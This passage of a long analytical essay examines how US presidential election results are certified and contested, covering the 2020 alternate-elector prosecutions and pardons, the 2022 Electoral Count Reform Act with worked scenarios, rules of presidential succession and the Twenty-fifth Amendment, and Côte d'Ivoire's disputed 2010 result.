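The defence is weakest for the planners. By 13 December Chesebro's plan no longer depended on the lawsuits, and he reportedly admitted in an email to Giuliani that Hawaii was different because a recount had been pending there. On the same day a Trump adviser, Jason Miller, told colleagues that the campaign would file lawsuits in four states just "to keep the effort going". In March 2022 David Carter, a federal judge deciding whether Eastman could keep his emails private, concluded that it was more likely than not that Trump had corruptly tried to obstruct the joint session. The case was civil, with a much lower standard of proof than a criminal trial, and Trump was not a party to it.

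### The prosecutions and the pardons

No criminal jury has decided whether the plan was legal. Prosecutors brought one federal case and five state cases, and by late 2026 only Wisconsin's was still moving towards a trial.

| Case | Defendants | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Trump | The special prosecutor dropped the case in late 2024, after Trump won the election |
| Michigan | The 16 alternate electors | A judge dismissed the case in September 2025 |
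| Georgia | Trump and 18 others | A judge dismissed the case in November 2025 |
| Arizona | 18 people, including the 11 alternate electors | The attorney general dropped the charges in June 2026 but plans to seek new ones |
| Nevada | The six alternate electors | A judge dismissed the case in August 2026, and the state said it would appeal |
| Wisconsin | Chesebro, Roman and James Troupis | The defendants have pleaded not guilty to forgery |

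Nobody faced charges in New Mexico or Pennsylvania, largely because the signers there had made their votes conditional.

An Arizona grand jury indicted 18 people in April 2024, including Giuliani and Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff, according to PBS News' *Arizona indicts 18 Republicans, including Giuliani, Meadows, over 2020 fake elector scheme* (2024). After the courts sent the case back, Attorney General Kris Mayes had until 19 June 2026 to begin new grand jury proceedings. She dismissed the charges the day before to avoid that deadline, according to Billeaud's *Arizona prosecutors dismissing fake elector case but vow to seek new indictment* (2026). Her office said it needed more time, partly because defendants had asked to testify. Giuliani's lawyer said the state had brought the case to punish his client for exercising his constitutional rights.

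The former defendants have since asked an appeals court to stop Mayes from ever charging them again (Riley, 2026, *Arizona's 'fake electors' seek to block future prosecution*). Mayes, a Democrat, won another term in November (Schutsky, 2026, *Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes wins reelection, Associated Press calls race*), so the election did not end the plan for a new indictment.

Wisconsin charged three people who had helped plan the scheme but none of the ten who signed. One of them, Troupis, a former judge, was Trump's lawyer in the state in 2020. Wisconsin Examiner's *Former Trump attorneys, aide plead not guilty in Wisconsin fake elector case* (2026) reports that the men pleaded not guilty on 16 June to 11 felony forgery charges. *Jim Troupis Says He Can’t Get Fair Trial in Madison* (van Wagtendonk, 2026) reports that Troupis wants the trial moved because he believes he cannot get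 a fair one there. This case may test the planners' intentions more directly than the others did, since Chesebro's memos began with Wisconsin.

None of the dismissals was a ruling that alternate electors may do this again. The federal case ended because the defendant was about to become President, and Arizona's because of a mistake before the grand jury. But the judges in Michigan and Nevada found too little evidence that the electors intended to deceive. This suggests prosecutors will struggle to convict people who sign such papers openly and say they believe their candidate won.

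In November 2025 Trump pardoned 77 people for their part in the effort, including Giuliani, Meadows, Eastman, Chesebro and many of the alternate electors. The pardon expressly excluded Trump. It had little immediate effect, because none of the people named faced federal charges and a President cannot pardon state crimes. But it removed the risk that a later administration would prosecute them federally for what they did in 2020. It also showed future participants that their candidate can protect them from federal punishment if he holds the presidency, so most of the deterrent has to come from the states.

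## What the 2022 reform closed and what it left open

Criminal law has done little to deter a repeat of the 2020 plan, so the main obstacle is now the statute that governs the count. Congress rewrote that statute as part of a large spending bill that became law on 29 December 2022. Senator Susan Collins (2022), in *Electoral Count Reform and Presidential Transition Improvement Act*, told the Senate that the reform bill had 39 cosponsors, including the leaders of both parties. Its drafters wanted Congress to receive one reliable certificate from each state, early enough for a court to correct it, so that Congress would have little reason to second-guess the state.

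### The routes that closed

In 2020 Trump and his allies asked state legislators to replace Biden's electors after the voting. A provision from 1845 gave them a possible excuse. It let a legislature decide how to appoint electors if the state's election had "failed to make a choice", a phrase Congress never defined. No state ever used the provision, but it came up in the disputes of 2000 and 2020. The 2022 reform repealed it. States must now appoint their electors on election day, under laws enacted before that day, and fill any vacancies under such laws too.

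The one remaining exception lets a state extend the period of voting after an "extraordinary and catastrophic" event, if its own law already allowed this. Collins had natural disasters and terrorist attacks in mind. According to Protect Democracy's *Understanding the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022* (2024), claims of fraud do not qualify, and the exception never lets a legislature choose the electors itself.

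The reform makes one official in each state, normally the governor, responsible for the certificate, which should also prevent a contest like Oregon's in 1876. That official must now issue the certificate at least six days before the electors meet, a deadline that used to be an optional safe harbour.

Each certificate must now carry a security feature. Collins suggested raised seals, watermarks or microprinted lines, and she wanted states to tell the Archivist in advance what to look for. Such features would help more against a competent forger than against papers like those of 2020, which came with no certificate at all.

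Congress must treat a properly issued certificate as "conclusive" and may count only the votes of the electors named in one and of anyone lawfully appointed to fill a vacancy among them. Congress therefore cannot count the votes of people who meet and vote without a certificate, and their papers cannot create the conflict that Eastman wanted Pence to find. The U.S. Code's *Counting electoral votes in Congress* (2022) also now limits the Vice President's role in the count to clerical duties, which contradicts Eastman's theory of the Vice President's powers.

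Members of Congress can still object, but one-fifth of each chamber must now sign the objection. With every seat filled, that means 20 senators and 87 representatives, where one of each used to be enough. Neither of the objections Congress debated in 2021 had that much support in the Senate. In his Senate testimony, *The Electoral Count Act*, the election law scholar Derek Muller (2022) points out that the 1969 objection might well have passed the new test, since 33 senators and 170 representatives voted for it.

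Members can object on only two grounds. One is that the state's electors were "not lawfully certified", which concerns how the state appointed them. The other is that an elector's vote was not "regularly given", which concerns what the elector did afterwards, such as voting on the wrong day. The votes count unless both chambers sustain the objection.

Congress first used these rules in January 2025, when no member objected to Trump's victory over Harris. It was an easy test because, as Muller (2025) argues in *Administering Presidential Elections and Counting Electoral Votes After Trump v. Anderson*, an objection had no real chance of succeeding while Trump's party controlled both chambers.

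### Sixteen votes from one state

A close election would test the rules harder. Suppose the outcome in 2028 depends on state X, which has 16 electors. Elsewhere, candidate A has won 268 electoral votes and candidate B has won 254.

| What happens in state X | A | B | Needed to win | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The governor certifies B's electors and Congress counts their votes | 268 | 270 | 270 of 538 | B wins |
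| The governor certifies A's electors and Congress counts their votes | 284 | 254 | 270 of 538 | A wins |
| The state appoints no electors | 268 | 254 | 262 of 522 | A wins |
| Both chambers find that the electors were not lawfully certified | 268 | 254 | 262 of 522 | A wins |
| Both chambers find that the votes were not regularly given | 268 | 254 | 270 of 538 | The House chooses |

The reform mostly settles the old question of how many votes make a majority. The total used to calculate the majority excludes electors a state fails to appoint and electors that both chambers decide the state did not lawfully certify. The Act does not expressly cover lawful electors who vote improperly. Protect Democracy presumes that they still count toward the total because the state appointed them, and Muller agrees.

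The stated ground of an objection could therefore decide the election. If majorities in both chambers wanted to discard X's votes for B, they could make A President by objecting to the certificate, or send the choice to the House by objecting to how the electors voted. The facts should determine which ground applies, but the two chambers would judge those facts themselves.

Protect Democracy regards the smaller total as a safeguard because a party can no longer force the election into the House by keeping one state's electors out of the count. In this example, though, keeping them out makes A President directly. A's supporters can therefore succeed without winning X if they stop it from appointing B's electors.

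### When the court order comes late

Recounts and lawsuits can change a state's result after the governor has certified its electors. Suppose the first count in state X puts candidate A slightly ahead, and the governor certifies A's electors on Wednesday 13 December 2028, but a recount then shows that candidate B won.

If a state or federal court orders a new certificate on Monday 18 December, the new certificate replaces the old one. B's electors vote the next day, and B wins by 270 to 268. The rule covers only orders that a court grants "prior to the date of the meeting of electors", so an order on the morning of the 19th may be too late.

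If the order comes on 22 December, A's electors will already have voted with a valid certificate. B's electors may not have voted, and the Constitution requires all electors to vote on the same day. Even if they met on the 19th as a precaution, as Kennedy's electors did in Hawaii, they would have had no certificate to attach. Congress could do little for B. If both chambers rejected A's electors from X as unlawfully certified, A would still win with 268 of the remaining 522 votes.

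B would have a better argument if the late order came from a federal court. A separate provision makes federal court rulings on federal questions about a certificate conclusive when Congress counts the votes, and it sets no deadline for those rulings. B could argue that such a ruling obliges Congress to count B's electors if they voted on the right day. A could reply that the deadline for court-ordered certificates would be pointless if a later ruling had the same effect. The text gives some support to both arguments.

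Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, thinks Congress made a "completely unforced error" here. In Harvard Law School's *Parsing the vulnerabilities of presidential elections*, he argues that the 2022 Act would have given Hawaii's votes to Nixon in 1960, although Kennedy won the recount. He also fears that someone could drag out a recount until the electors had voted. His colleague Larry Schwartztol is more optimistic because the Act provides for fast federal review. He doesn't see "a straight line" for anyone trying to subvert the result. Both think judges might have to answer hard new questions quickly.

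Muller defends the firm deadline because under the old rules nobody could be sure when a state's result was final, and people could use a pending lawsuit to keep the question open. Arizona's officials sent Congress an update as late as 4 January 2021. He adds that states usually certify well before the deadline. Delaware's governor signed on 18 November 2020, nearly four weeks before the electors met, which would have left far more than six days for a challenge.

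States can also adapt their own procedures. In Iowa, a court that hears a challenge to a presidential result must rule at least six days before the electors meet, and the loser cannot appeal. Hamilton, in *State Implementation of the Electoral Count Reform Act*, quotes the law professor Cass Sunstein's remark that the reform works by making "state law decisive". The risk of a late recount therefore depends on how quickly each state's law ends disputes.

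Muller's answer is convincing for most elections, but it doesn't help in a case like Hawaii's, where officials were counting in good faith and needed more time. The reform produces an earlier result at a small risk of choosing the wrong winner. The armed forces need to know whom to obey by 20 January, so they have more to gain from that trade-off than the voters of X would.

### Governors and legislatures that defy the voters

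In Democracy Docket's *A Trap or Not?* (2022), the Democratic lawyer Marc Elias thought it dangerous to make a governor's certificate conclusive when the governor might be someone who denied the 2020 election result. Kari Lake and Doug Mastriano, who both denied it, were then running for governor. Elias also criticised the short time the bill allowed for lawsuits and its brief treatment of state courts.

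Muller replied that "conclusive" limits only Congress. The word had been in the 1887 Act for 135 years, and no court had read it as removing judges' power to review a result. A post on Election Law Blog went further, arguing that the Act protects only governors' certificates that comply with state law, so a certificate naming the loser would get no protection and Congress would have to follow the court that corrected it.

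That reading fits the text, but it requires someone to establish that the governor broke state law. A court order settles the matter if it arrives before the electors meet. Without one, members of Congress would have to argue that the electors were "not lawfully certified". Muller reads this ground for objection narrowly, as a check that the certificate meets the Act's requirements. But one of those requirements is compliance with state law, so a determined majority could present almost any complaint about how a state ran its election as a defect in the certificate.

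A late certificate raises a similar problem. The Act requires the governor to sign by the deadline but does not specify what happens if the governor signs two days late without a court order. Congress could still treat the certificate as conclusive, or it could decide that the certificate did not meet the Act's requirements.

Congress designed the three-judge panels and the fast route to the Supreme Court to deal with a governor who refuses to certify or certifies the wrong electors. The Supreme Court can decline to hear a case, but the timetable is meant to produce a final order by the day before the electors meet. If the governor waited until the certification deadline, the courts would have five or six days to resolve the case and any appeal.

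Muller expects courts to limit this route to candidates whose electors would have won without the error. He compares the rule to one that stopped Jill Stein from getting a recount in Michigan in 2016, after she won 1.07% of the vote.

The candidate also needs a claim under existing federal law, because Collins told the Senate that these provisions created no new right to sue. This could be a problem because a governor's duty to certify the right electors comes mostly from state law, and federal courts generally cannot order state officials to obey state law. Muller suggests that the candidate could claim a violation of due process or equal protection instead. The post on Election Law Blog expresses confidence that federal judges would step in on that basis if the state's courts failed. Muller is more cautious, noting that a federal court might hold back because Congress can refuse to count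 the votes. Candidates and voters can still sue in state court, which may well be quicker.

In state X, the outcome would depend almost entirely on those courts. If B won the state but the governor certified A's electors, and no judge intervened in time, A would have 284 votes. Congress could not replace them with B's electors, who would have no certificate. It could only reject A's electors from X, and A would still win with 268 of the remaining 522 votes. If instead A won X and the governor certified B's electors, both chambers could reject them and A would win by the same count. An objection in Congress can therefore undo a false certificate only when the real winner has a majority of the remaining electors.

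Matthew Seligman described how a dishonest governor and one friendly chamber of Congress could steal a state's votes under the old Act. That combination could still succeed in Congress, because both chambers must agree to reject a certificate. The reform improves on the old Act by letting a court replace the certificate before Congress counts the votes.

A legislature might also try to control the electors themselves. In *Chiafalo v. Washington*, the Supreme Court held that a state may make electors keep their promise to support the candidate its voters chose. In their book *How to Steal a Presidential Election*, Lessig and Seligman fear that a legislature could use the same power to order electors to vote for someone else.

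After election day, the reform stops legislators from changing how the state appoints electors, but it doesn't expressly forbid a law telling the electors how to vote. If B's electors in X obeyed such a law, A would win with 284 electoral votes. Both chambers might reject the votes as not "regularly given", since Collins thought that phrase covered votes cast under duress. If they did, the House would choose the President, and B would still have lost the majority the voters provided.

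### Refusals in the counties

A governor's certificate depends on results from counties and towns, where a local board might refuse to certify. The usual remedy is a writ of mandamus, a court order to carry out a duty that the law gives officials no choice about. In June 2022 a county board in New Mexico refused to certify a primary election's results. The secretary of state went to the state's supreme court, which ordered the board to certify them. According to Muller, the order came about 48 hours after the refusal.

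Muller later wrote in a newspaper essay that "No single election official or group of them can stymie an election." He accepted that refusals can still confuse the public and damage trust in the result. The New Mexico case supports his view where officials have no real dispute to resolve, because a judge can order them to do a routine job without a long trial. But that case involved a primary, and the whole country was not waiting for the court's ruling.

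Genuine disputes take longer. After Minnesota's Senate election in November 2008, Al Franken asked the state's supreme court to order the governor to sign his election certificate. The court refused because a lawsuit over the result was still pending. The governor signed on 30 June 2009, almost eight months after the election. Minnesota could manage with one senator in the meantime, but in the 2028 presidential election the states will have 36 days after election day to issue their certificates.

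Local officials in X who wanted A to win would only have to keep the state from certifying B's electors until after the day the electors vote. They would not have to alter any ballots. The plan would be difficult, because they would probably have to defy a court order and state officials would have to fail to find a way around them. It would be more plausible if the refusal to certify coincided with a close recount, when a judge could not immediately tell whether the officials were obstructing the result or had a reason to wait.

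### A Congress that sets its own rules aside

The Act cannot force Congress to follow it. Muller writes in his 2025 article that Congress is bound only "to the extent Congress chooses to be bound". One Congress cannot bind the next, and before each count the two chambers pass a resolution adopting the statute's procedure, usually without debate. They could agree on different rules, and Muller doubts that any court would review what they did.

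He draws a parallel with a disputed House seat in Indiana. State officials certified the Republican Rick McIntyre as the winner of the 1984 election by 34 votes. The Democratic majority in the House declined to seat him, ran its own recount and gave the seat to his opponent, Frank McCloskey. Some Republican voters sued, arguing that the House had ignored its own statute on contested elections. Antonin Scalia, then an appeals court judge, doubted that a court could ever examine such a complaint and held that the case was over once the House had decided.

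The comparison is imperfect because the Constitution expressly lets each chamber judge its own members' elections, whereas for the presidency it provides only that the votes "shall then be counted". Under the current Act, one chamber also cannot reject a state's electors on its own. The comparison is still useful because McIntyre did not get the seat even though he had a state certificate.

Members of Congress have also disregarded the word "conclusive" before. It was in the 1887 Act, and members still objected to Ohio's votes in 2005 and to several states' votes in 2021. Muller argues that a clear rule makes this harder to justify. Members who want to depart from it have to do so openly and persuade both chambers. Because both parties wrote the reform, neither can easily dismiss it as the other's work.

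Party politics also offers some protection. A party that has just lost the presidency would normally need majorities in both chambers to throw out the winner's votes, and Muller thinks it is unlikely to have them. The process would also be slow. If the winner had carried 30 states and the objection to each took two and a half hours, the work would take more than three days without a break. The statute bars further recesses once the count has gone on for five days, so members could not easily keep postponing the result.

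Objectors would have a more respectable argument if the winner's eligibility were in dispute. In *Trump v. Anderson* (2024), the Supreme Court held that states cannot keep a presidential candidate off the ballot under the Fourteenth Amendment's ban on officials who have engaged in insurrection. Muller thinks Congress can still refuse to count electoral votes for an ineligible candidate, on the ground that they were not "regularly given." In 1873, Congress rejected three Georgia votes for Horace Greeley, who had died before the electors met.

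If Congress rejected the winner's votes, the runner-up would still lack a majority, because the rejected electors would remain in the total. The House would then choose from the three candidates with the most electoral votes. Muller imagines Trump with 277 votes and Harris with 261. If Congress rejected all of Trump's votes, Harris would be the only candidate the House could choose. But if one Republican elector in Wyoming had voted for J. D. Vance as President, the House could choose Vance. A party that expected Congress to reject its candidate's votes could arrange such a vote in December. Muller urges Congress not to reject votes on this ground in a contentious case unless it has set a clear procedure before the election, but the Act does not require Congress to follow his advice.

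Some lawyers have long doubted that Congress may regulate the count by statute. In his 2022 testimony, Muller argues that it may, based on its powers to set the time for choosing electors, to count their votes and to pass laws needed for those tasks. He also notes that both chambers have appointed tellers to count the votes since 1793. The people who adopted the Twelfth Amendment in 1804 therefore already knew how Congress conducted the count when they repeated the Constitution's original wording about it.

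Muller finds the case for giving the Vice President power over the count weak even without the statute. Under the Constitution, the President of the Senate shall "open all the certificates and the votes shall then be counted," and the switch to the passive voice suggests that someone else counts them. He adds that when the Vice President is absent, the theory would give a single senator a power that Congress as a whole lacked.

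These are good arguments, but the statute would not stop a Vice President who rejected them and considered it unconstitutional. Collins said the new wording confirmed what most people already believed about the office. If a Vice President did defy the statute, the two chambers would have to overrule him or her, and officers waiting for the declaration would have to decide whether to accept one that the Vice President made in defiance of the chambers.

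### Two apparent winners

The reform also changed how the government helps the next President prepare. In 2020 that help depended on Emily Murphy, the head of the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal offices and supplies. On 23 November she asked Congress to consider changing the law. The reform added the new rules to the *Presidential Transition Act of 1963*.

If more than one candidate has still not conceded five days after the election (12 November in 2028), each of them becomes an "apparent successful candidate". GSA's *Our role in presidential transitions* explains that the agency then automatically offers its services to all of them, without having to pick a winner. They can get office space and money for staff, and officials must try to give them equal access to government information.

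GSA's head may narrow the field to one candidate once it is "substantially certain" who will win. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* points out that the Act does not explicitly give any official the authority to determine the winner, although it sets out when GSA must treat one candidate as the only one. The tests follow the stages of the election:

- The candidate has a majority of pledged electors, based on certified results, and all recounts and lawsuits over the results have ended.
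- If nobody meets that test, a candidate wins a majority when the electors vote.
- If there is still no single candidate, Congress declares one elected at the joint session.

Votes from a state that appoints two slates of electors do not count towards either of the first two tests. This rule is odd because the reform was supposed to leave each state with a single slate. If X appointed two, A would have 268 votes and B 254, so neither would reach 270. Both could remain apparent winners until 6 January, eight weeks after the arrangement began.

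During that time both candidates might learn a good deal about the armed forces. The Act requires outgoing officials to prepare a classified summary of major military and covert operations, threats to national security and pending decisions about the use of force, and to give it to "the apparent successful candidate" as soon as possible after the election. That phrase refers to one person, but the rule on equal access suggests that both candidates should see the summary.

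Neither candidate gains any military authority this way, though one of them may be the sitting President, who keeps that authority until noon on 20 January. If engineers used GSA's list or the delivery of the classified summary as an early official sign of who the next commander will be, automated forces could record two future commanders for most of November and December in a disputed election.

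## When a formal certificate does not name the lawful commander

Gerald Ford became commander-in-chief in August 1974 although no elector had ever voted for him. Richard Nixon and Spiro Agnew had won the 1972 election, and Congress had counted their electoral votes without any doubt about who had won. As the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Succession* recounts, Agnew then resigned, Congress approved Ford as his replacement, and Nixon resigned too. Ford was President for the next two years and five months, and anyone who relied on the 1972 election documents to identify the commander-in-chief during that time would have picked the wrong man.

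So even a single, undisputed certificate is not always enough to identify the lawful commander. Under American law, someone else commands in several situations, and the rules for these are spread over three constitutional amendments and a statute. Elsewhere, certification has failed more seriously because people disputed the certifying body itself.

### Who commands when the usual process fails

An acting President has full command of the armed forces, although the person does not hold the office of President.

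| Situation | Who commands | Under which text | What records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a majority of electors, and the House chooses in time | The House's choice, from noon on 20 January | Twelfth Amendment | The House's record of its vote |
| The House is deadlocked at noon, but there is a Vice President-elect | The Vice President-elect, as acting President | Twentieth Amendment, section 3 | The record of the Vice President's election |
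| The count is unfinished at noon, or both offices are undecided | The Speaker of the House, then others in a fixed order, as acting President | Twentieth Amendment, section 3, and the Presidential Succession Act | The Speaker's resignation from Congress |
| The President-elect dies before noon | The Vice President-elect, as President | Twentieth Amendment, section 3 | The declaration of the Vice President's election, with proof of the death |
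| The President-elect fails to qualify | The Vice President-elect, as acting President | Twentieth Amendment, section 3 | No prescribed document |
| A President dies, resigns or loses office in mid-term | The Vice President, as President | Twenty-fifth Amendment, section 1 | A signed resignation or the Senate's judgment; no prescribed document for a death |
| A President hands over power temporarily | The Vice President, as acting President | Twenty-fifth Amendment, section 3 | The President's letter to two leaders of Congress |
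| Others declare the President unable to serve | The Vice President, as acting President | Twenty-fifth Amendment, section 4 | A written declaration to the same two leaders |

None of these documents comes from a governor, and the law does not require anyone to send them to the Defense Department.

### When the House chooses

A tie of 269 electoral votes each would leave no candidate with a majority, and a strong third candidate or electors who broke their pledges could do the same. Congress would then hold a contingent election, which the Congressional Research Service's *Contingent Election of the President and Vice President by Congress* (2020) describes. The House chooses the President from the top three candidates. Each state has one vote, so California's 52 representatives together count as much as Wyoming's one, and a candidate needs 26 states to win. The Senate chooses the Vice President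 from the top two candidates, and the winner needs the votes of 51 senators.

Reaching 26 states could be difficult because a state's delegation can split evenly. When the House chose a President in 1825, a state whose members gave no candidate a majority had to mark its ballot "divided". Today's House could adopt a different rule. If it kept that one, and 24 states backed candidate A, 22 backed candidate B and four were divided, A would be ahead but would not be President, and the House would have to keep voting.

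In 1801 the House had to choose the president because Thomas Jefferson had tied with his running mate, Aaron Burr. Jefferson had eight states and needed nine. The result stayed the same for 35 ballots between 11 and 17 February, and some of his supporters threatened to take up arms. On the 36th ballot a Federalist from Vermont cast a blank vote, other states shifted, and Jefferson won with ten. The House still had more than two weeks before the new term began on 4 March. If the House started voting on 6 January 2029, it would have two weeks in total before the new term began on 20 January.

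The Vice President's announcement at the joint session would be accurate in such a case, but it would name no President. A 2022 law requires both chambers to enter this announcement in their journals, but it creates no equivalent certificate for a President whom the House chooses afterwards. When the House chose the President in 1825, members voted by secret paper ballot behind closed doors. The Congressional Research Service expects strong pressure for an open session if the House has to choose again. An open session would at least let officers see the result for themselves.

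### Noon without a President

The Twentieth Amendment, as printed in the Constitution Annotated, distinguishes becoming President from acting as President. If the President-elect has died by noon on 20 January, the Vice President-elect "shall become President" and serves the whole term. If the House has not yet chosen anyone, or the President-elect has failed to qualify, the Vice President-elect only acts as President until a President qualifies.

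If the President-elect died, the armed forces would have a valid declaration that named a dead person. It would also name the Vice President-elect, who would be the lawful commander, but a reader would need to know about the death.

The law is less complete if a candidate dies while the House is choosing a President. *Of Death and Deadlocks* (Kalt, 2017) examines the section of the Twentieth Amendment that lets Congress legislate for this. The Presidential Succession Act of 1947 determines who acts as President in the meantime, but not whether the House may elect a substitute.

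That Act, now the U.S. Code's *Vacancy in offices of both President and Vice President* (2024), also applies if there is no Vice President-elect. The Speaker acts as President after resigning from the speakership and the House. Next in line is the president pro tempore, who presides over the Senate when the Vice President is absent, followed by the Cabinet, beginning with the Secretary of State. The Act refers to a "failure to qualify" and doesn't mention an unfinished election. The Congressional Research Service reads it as covering one, which makes sense because a person must be elected before they can qualify.

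The Speaker would command only until a President or Vice President qualified. Suppose the Speaker takes over at noon on 20 January 2029, a Vice President elected by the Senate takes over on the 23rd, and a President elected by the House takes office on the 30th. The armed forces would have had three new lawful commanders in eleven days.

A Speaker might well decline to give up a seat in Congress for three days in power. The resignation could also change the House's vote. If the Speaker's party had a majority of one in the Speaker's state delegation, losing that member would leave the delegation evenly split.

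If both congressional leaders declined or their posts were vacant, command would pass to a Cabinet officer whom the Senate had confirmed. Cabinet officers do not automatically lose their jobs when a President's term ends, so the outgoing President's Secretary of State could become acting commander-in-chief at noon without having been elected. Both congressional posts have been vacant during a crisis before, for the 79 days that President James Garfield lived after an assassin shot him in July 1881.

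Such a Cabinet officer could also lose command quickly. The Act lets a "qualified and prior-entitled individual" take over, and the Congressional Research Service understands this to include a newly elected Speaker. Under that reading, the House could replace the commander-in-chief by electing a Speaker willing to serve.

### Whether the Speaker may take command

People have long argued about whether the Constitution allows congressional leaders in the line of succession. Article II lets Congress declare "what Officer shall then act as President" when no President or Vice President is able to serve. At a Senate hearing in 2003, the lawyer Miller Baker argued that this wording excludes the Speaker and the president pro tempore. The Constitution bars anyone who holds an "Office under the United States" from sitting in Congress, so in his view a member of Congress cannot be such an officer.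 James Madison took the same side in 1792. According to the Tenth Amendment Center, so did Akhil and Vikram Amar in an influential 1995 article.

Supporters of the 1947 Act can point out that Congress put both leaders in the line of succession in 1792, when its members included other people who had helped write the Constitution. The law professor Howard Wasserman told the same hearing that Article II uses "Officer" here without adding "of the United States", so the word may have a broader meaning. Article I describes the Speaker as an officer of the House. The Supreme Court treated a representative as an officer in *Lamar v. United States* in 1916, but that case concerned a law against impersonating officials, so it is a weak guide to who may command the armed forces.

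The precedent of 1792 is also weaker than it looks. John Feerick, a historian of succession, suggests that Federalist senators wanted to keep the Secretary of State, Thomas Jefferson, out of the line of succession. Congress switched to Cabinet officers in 1886 and restored its own leaders in 1947, after President Harry Truman argued that elected officials should come before a President's appointees.

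The Speaker must resign to act as President. This prevents one person from holding two incompatible jobs, but it creates a further difficulty because the acting President no longer holds the office that provided the claim to the role.

The objection seems weaker on inauguration day than in the middle of a term. The Twentieth Amendment lets Congress declare "who shall then act as President" and calls that individual "such person", without mentioning an officer. A Speaker who stepped in because nobody had won by noon could rely on this wording, but one who stepped in after an attack killed the President and Vice President in 2030 would have to rely on Article II.

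In that situation the Secretary of State could also claim command, arguing that Congress had no power to put the Speaker first. The Speaker would have a letter of resignation, and the Secretary would have a record of Senate confirmation. Both documents would be genuine, so the armed forces could face two rival claims to command even if nobody had forged or miscounted anything.

### A change in mid-term

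The Twenty-fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, covers most changes of President during a term. The Vice President becomes President at once if the President dies, resigns or is removed after an impeachment trial. When William Henry Harrison died in 1841, people argued over whether John Tyler had become President or was only acting as one. Congress began to call him President, and the amendment later made that practice part of the Constitution.

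When a President leaves office early, the paperwork depends on the cause. Federal law requires a President who resigns to sign a written statement and deliver it to the Secretary of State's office. A President convicted in an impeachment trial is removed by the Senate's judgment. No document is needed when a President dies, so the Vice President may be in command before anyone has had time to write one.

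Command can also change hands for a few hours. Under section 3 of the amendment, a President can transfer power to the Vice President by writing to the Speaker and the president pro tempore, and take it back with a second letter. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (2024) lists two uses by George W. Bush, in 2002 and 2007, and one by Joe Biden in 2021, all during routine medical procedures under anaesthetic. Each time, the President whom the electors had chosen was still in office but not in command.

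### A President who disputes being unable to serve

Section 4 covers a President who cannot or will not step aside. The Vice President and a majority of the heads of the executive departments (currently eight of fifteen) can declare in writing that the President is unable to do the job. The Vice President takes over immediately, but the President keeps the title and can contest the declaration.

Suppose a Vice President uses section 4 on Monday 5 March 2029, and the President objects two days later.

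| Date | What happens | Who commands |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | The Vice President and eight department heads send their declaration | The Vice President |
| 7 March | The President writes that no inability exists | The Vice President, on the usual reading |
| 11 March | The four days for repeating the declaration end | The Vice President if they have repeated it, otherwise the President |
| 1 April | The 21 days for Congress to decide end, if it was in session on 11 March | The Vice President if two-thirds of both chambers have agreed, otherwise the President |

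If Congress were not in session, it would have 48 hours to assemble, and the last date would be 3 April. The dispute could end sooner. *Other Questions*, a chapter in a book on section 4, notes that the President can return before the four days are up if the Vice President or the Cabinet agrees.

The most dangerous period is from 7 to 11 March. The amendment provides that the President "shall resume" power unless the others repeat their declaration within four days. In the Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Succession Amendment*, Feerick, who helped draft the amendment, writes that the President stays out of power during the wait. That reading better suits a procedure meant for a President who may be too ill to recognise it. But someone reading the text quickly could think that the President resumes power on 7 March and keeps command until the others respond. Goldstein, in *Talking Trump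 and the Twenty-Fifth Amendment*, warns that political actors could use mistaken readings of section 4 to frustrate it. A President who sent orders to the armed forces on 8 March could quote the text to justify them.

Officers might also struggle to tell whether the first declaration was valid. If two of the eight signatures came from acting secretaries, the President could argue that only six counted. The drafting history suggests that acting secretaries may take part, though some senators doubted it in 1965. A President who learned of the plan could try to dismiss the secretaries before they signed. Woodrow Wilson fired his Secretary of State after hearing that he had called Cabinet meetings while Wilson was ill.

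Nobody certifies that a majority signed the declaration. It goes to the Speaker and the president pro tempore but doesn't need their approval. *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (Just Security, 2026), an article based on a Yale law clinic's guide, concludes that power passes when the officials send the letter, before anyone has received it. Even the two recipients might therefore not know, for a short time, who commands.

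The amendment also leaves "unable" undefined. Vice President Pence refused to use section 4 after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, writing that it was for incapacity, not punishment. The Yale clinic would let officials who had consulted doctors infer a medical inability from a President's conduct, but would not let them remove a President over policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 7* (2024), courts may leave the matter to the politicians because the Constitution gives them the decision.

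Officials have never used section 4, but people keep proposing it. International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump and the 25th Amendment* (2026) explained in November how the section could transfer Trump's powers to J. D. Vance. The procedure requires the Vice President to take part, so if an explosion left both the President and the Vice President unconscious, there would be no clear statutory procedure for establishing that the next person in line should take over. Some scholars think that person could make the decision, which would mean accepting a new commander largely on his or her own word.

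### Two official winners in Côte d'Ivoire

In the American cases, the election certificate is sound but incomplete or out of date. In Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela, people disagreed about whether an official result was true when the authorities announced it.

| Election | Who announced the result | Figures | Legal basis claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire, 28 November 2010 | Independent Electoral Commission | Alassane Ouattara 54.1%, Laurent Gbagbo 45.9% | Its duty to count the votes and announce provisional results |
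| Côte d'Ivoire, 28 November 2010 | Constitutional Council | Gbagbo 51.45%, Ouattara 48.55% | Its power to settle disputes and proclaim the final result |
| Venezuela, 28 July 2024 | National Electoral Council | Nicolás Maduro 51.95%, Edmundo González 43.18% | Its power to add up the votes and proclaim the winner |
| Venezuela, 28 July 2024 | The opposition, from tally sheets covering more than 80% of voting machines | González 67%, Maduro 30% | Party witnesses' right to copies of the sheets |

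Gbagbo was the sitting President of Côte d'Ivoire, and Ouattara was a former prime minister. The electoral commission announced Ouattara's victory on 2 December, after missing a three-day deadline. The Constitutional Council, whose head was an ally of Gbagbo, held that the commission had lost its authority by being late. On 3 December it cancelled roughly 600,000 votes from seven northern departments, about nine in ten of them for Ouattara, and proclaimed Gbagbo the winner.

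On a simple reading of the constitution, Gbagbo had the better document, because the commission's result was provisional and the Council's was final. But if the Council found irregularities serious enough to have affected the outcome, Ivorian electoral law provided for a new vote within 45 days, not for the Council to discard the results from the suspect areas and declare the other candidate elected. The Council therefore had the power to issue a final result but seems to have used it in a way the law did not allow.

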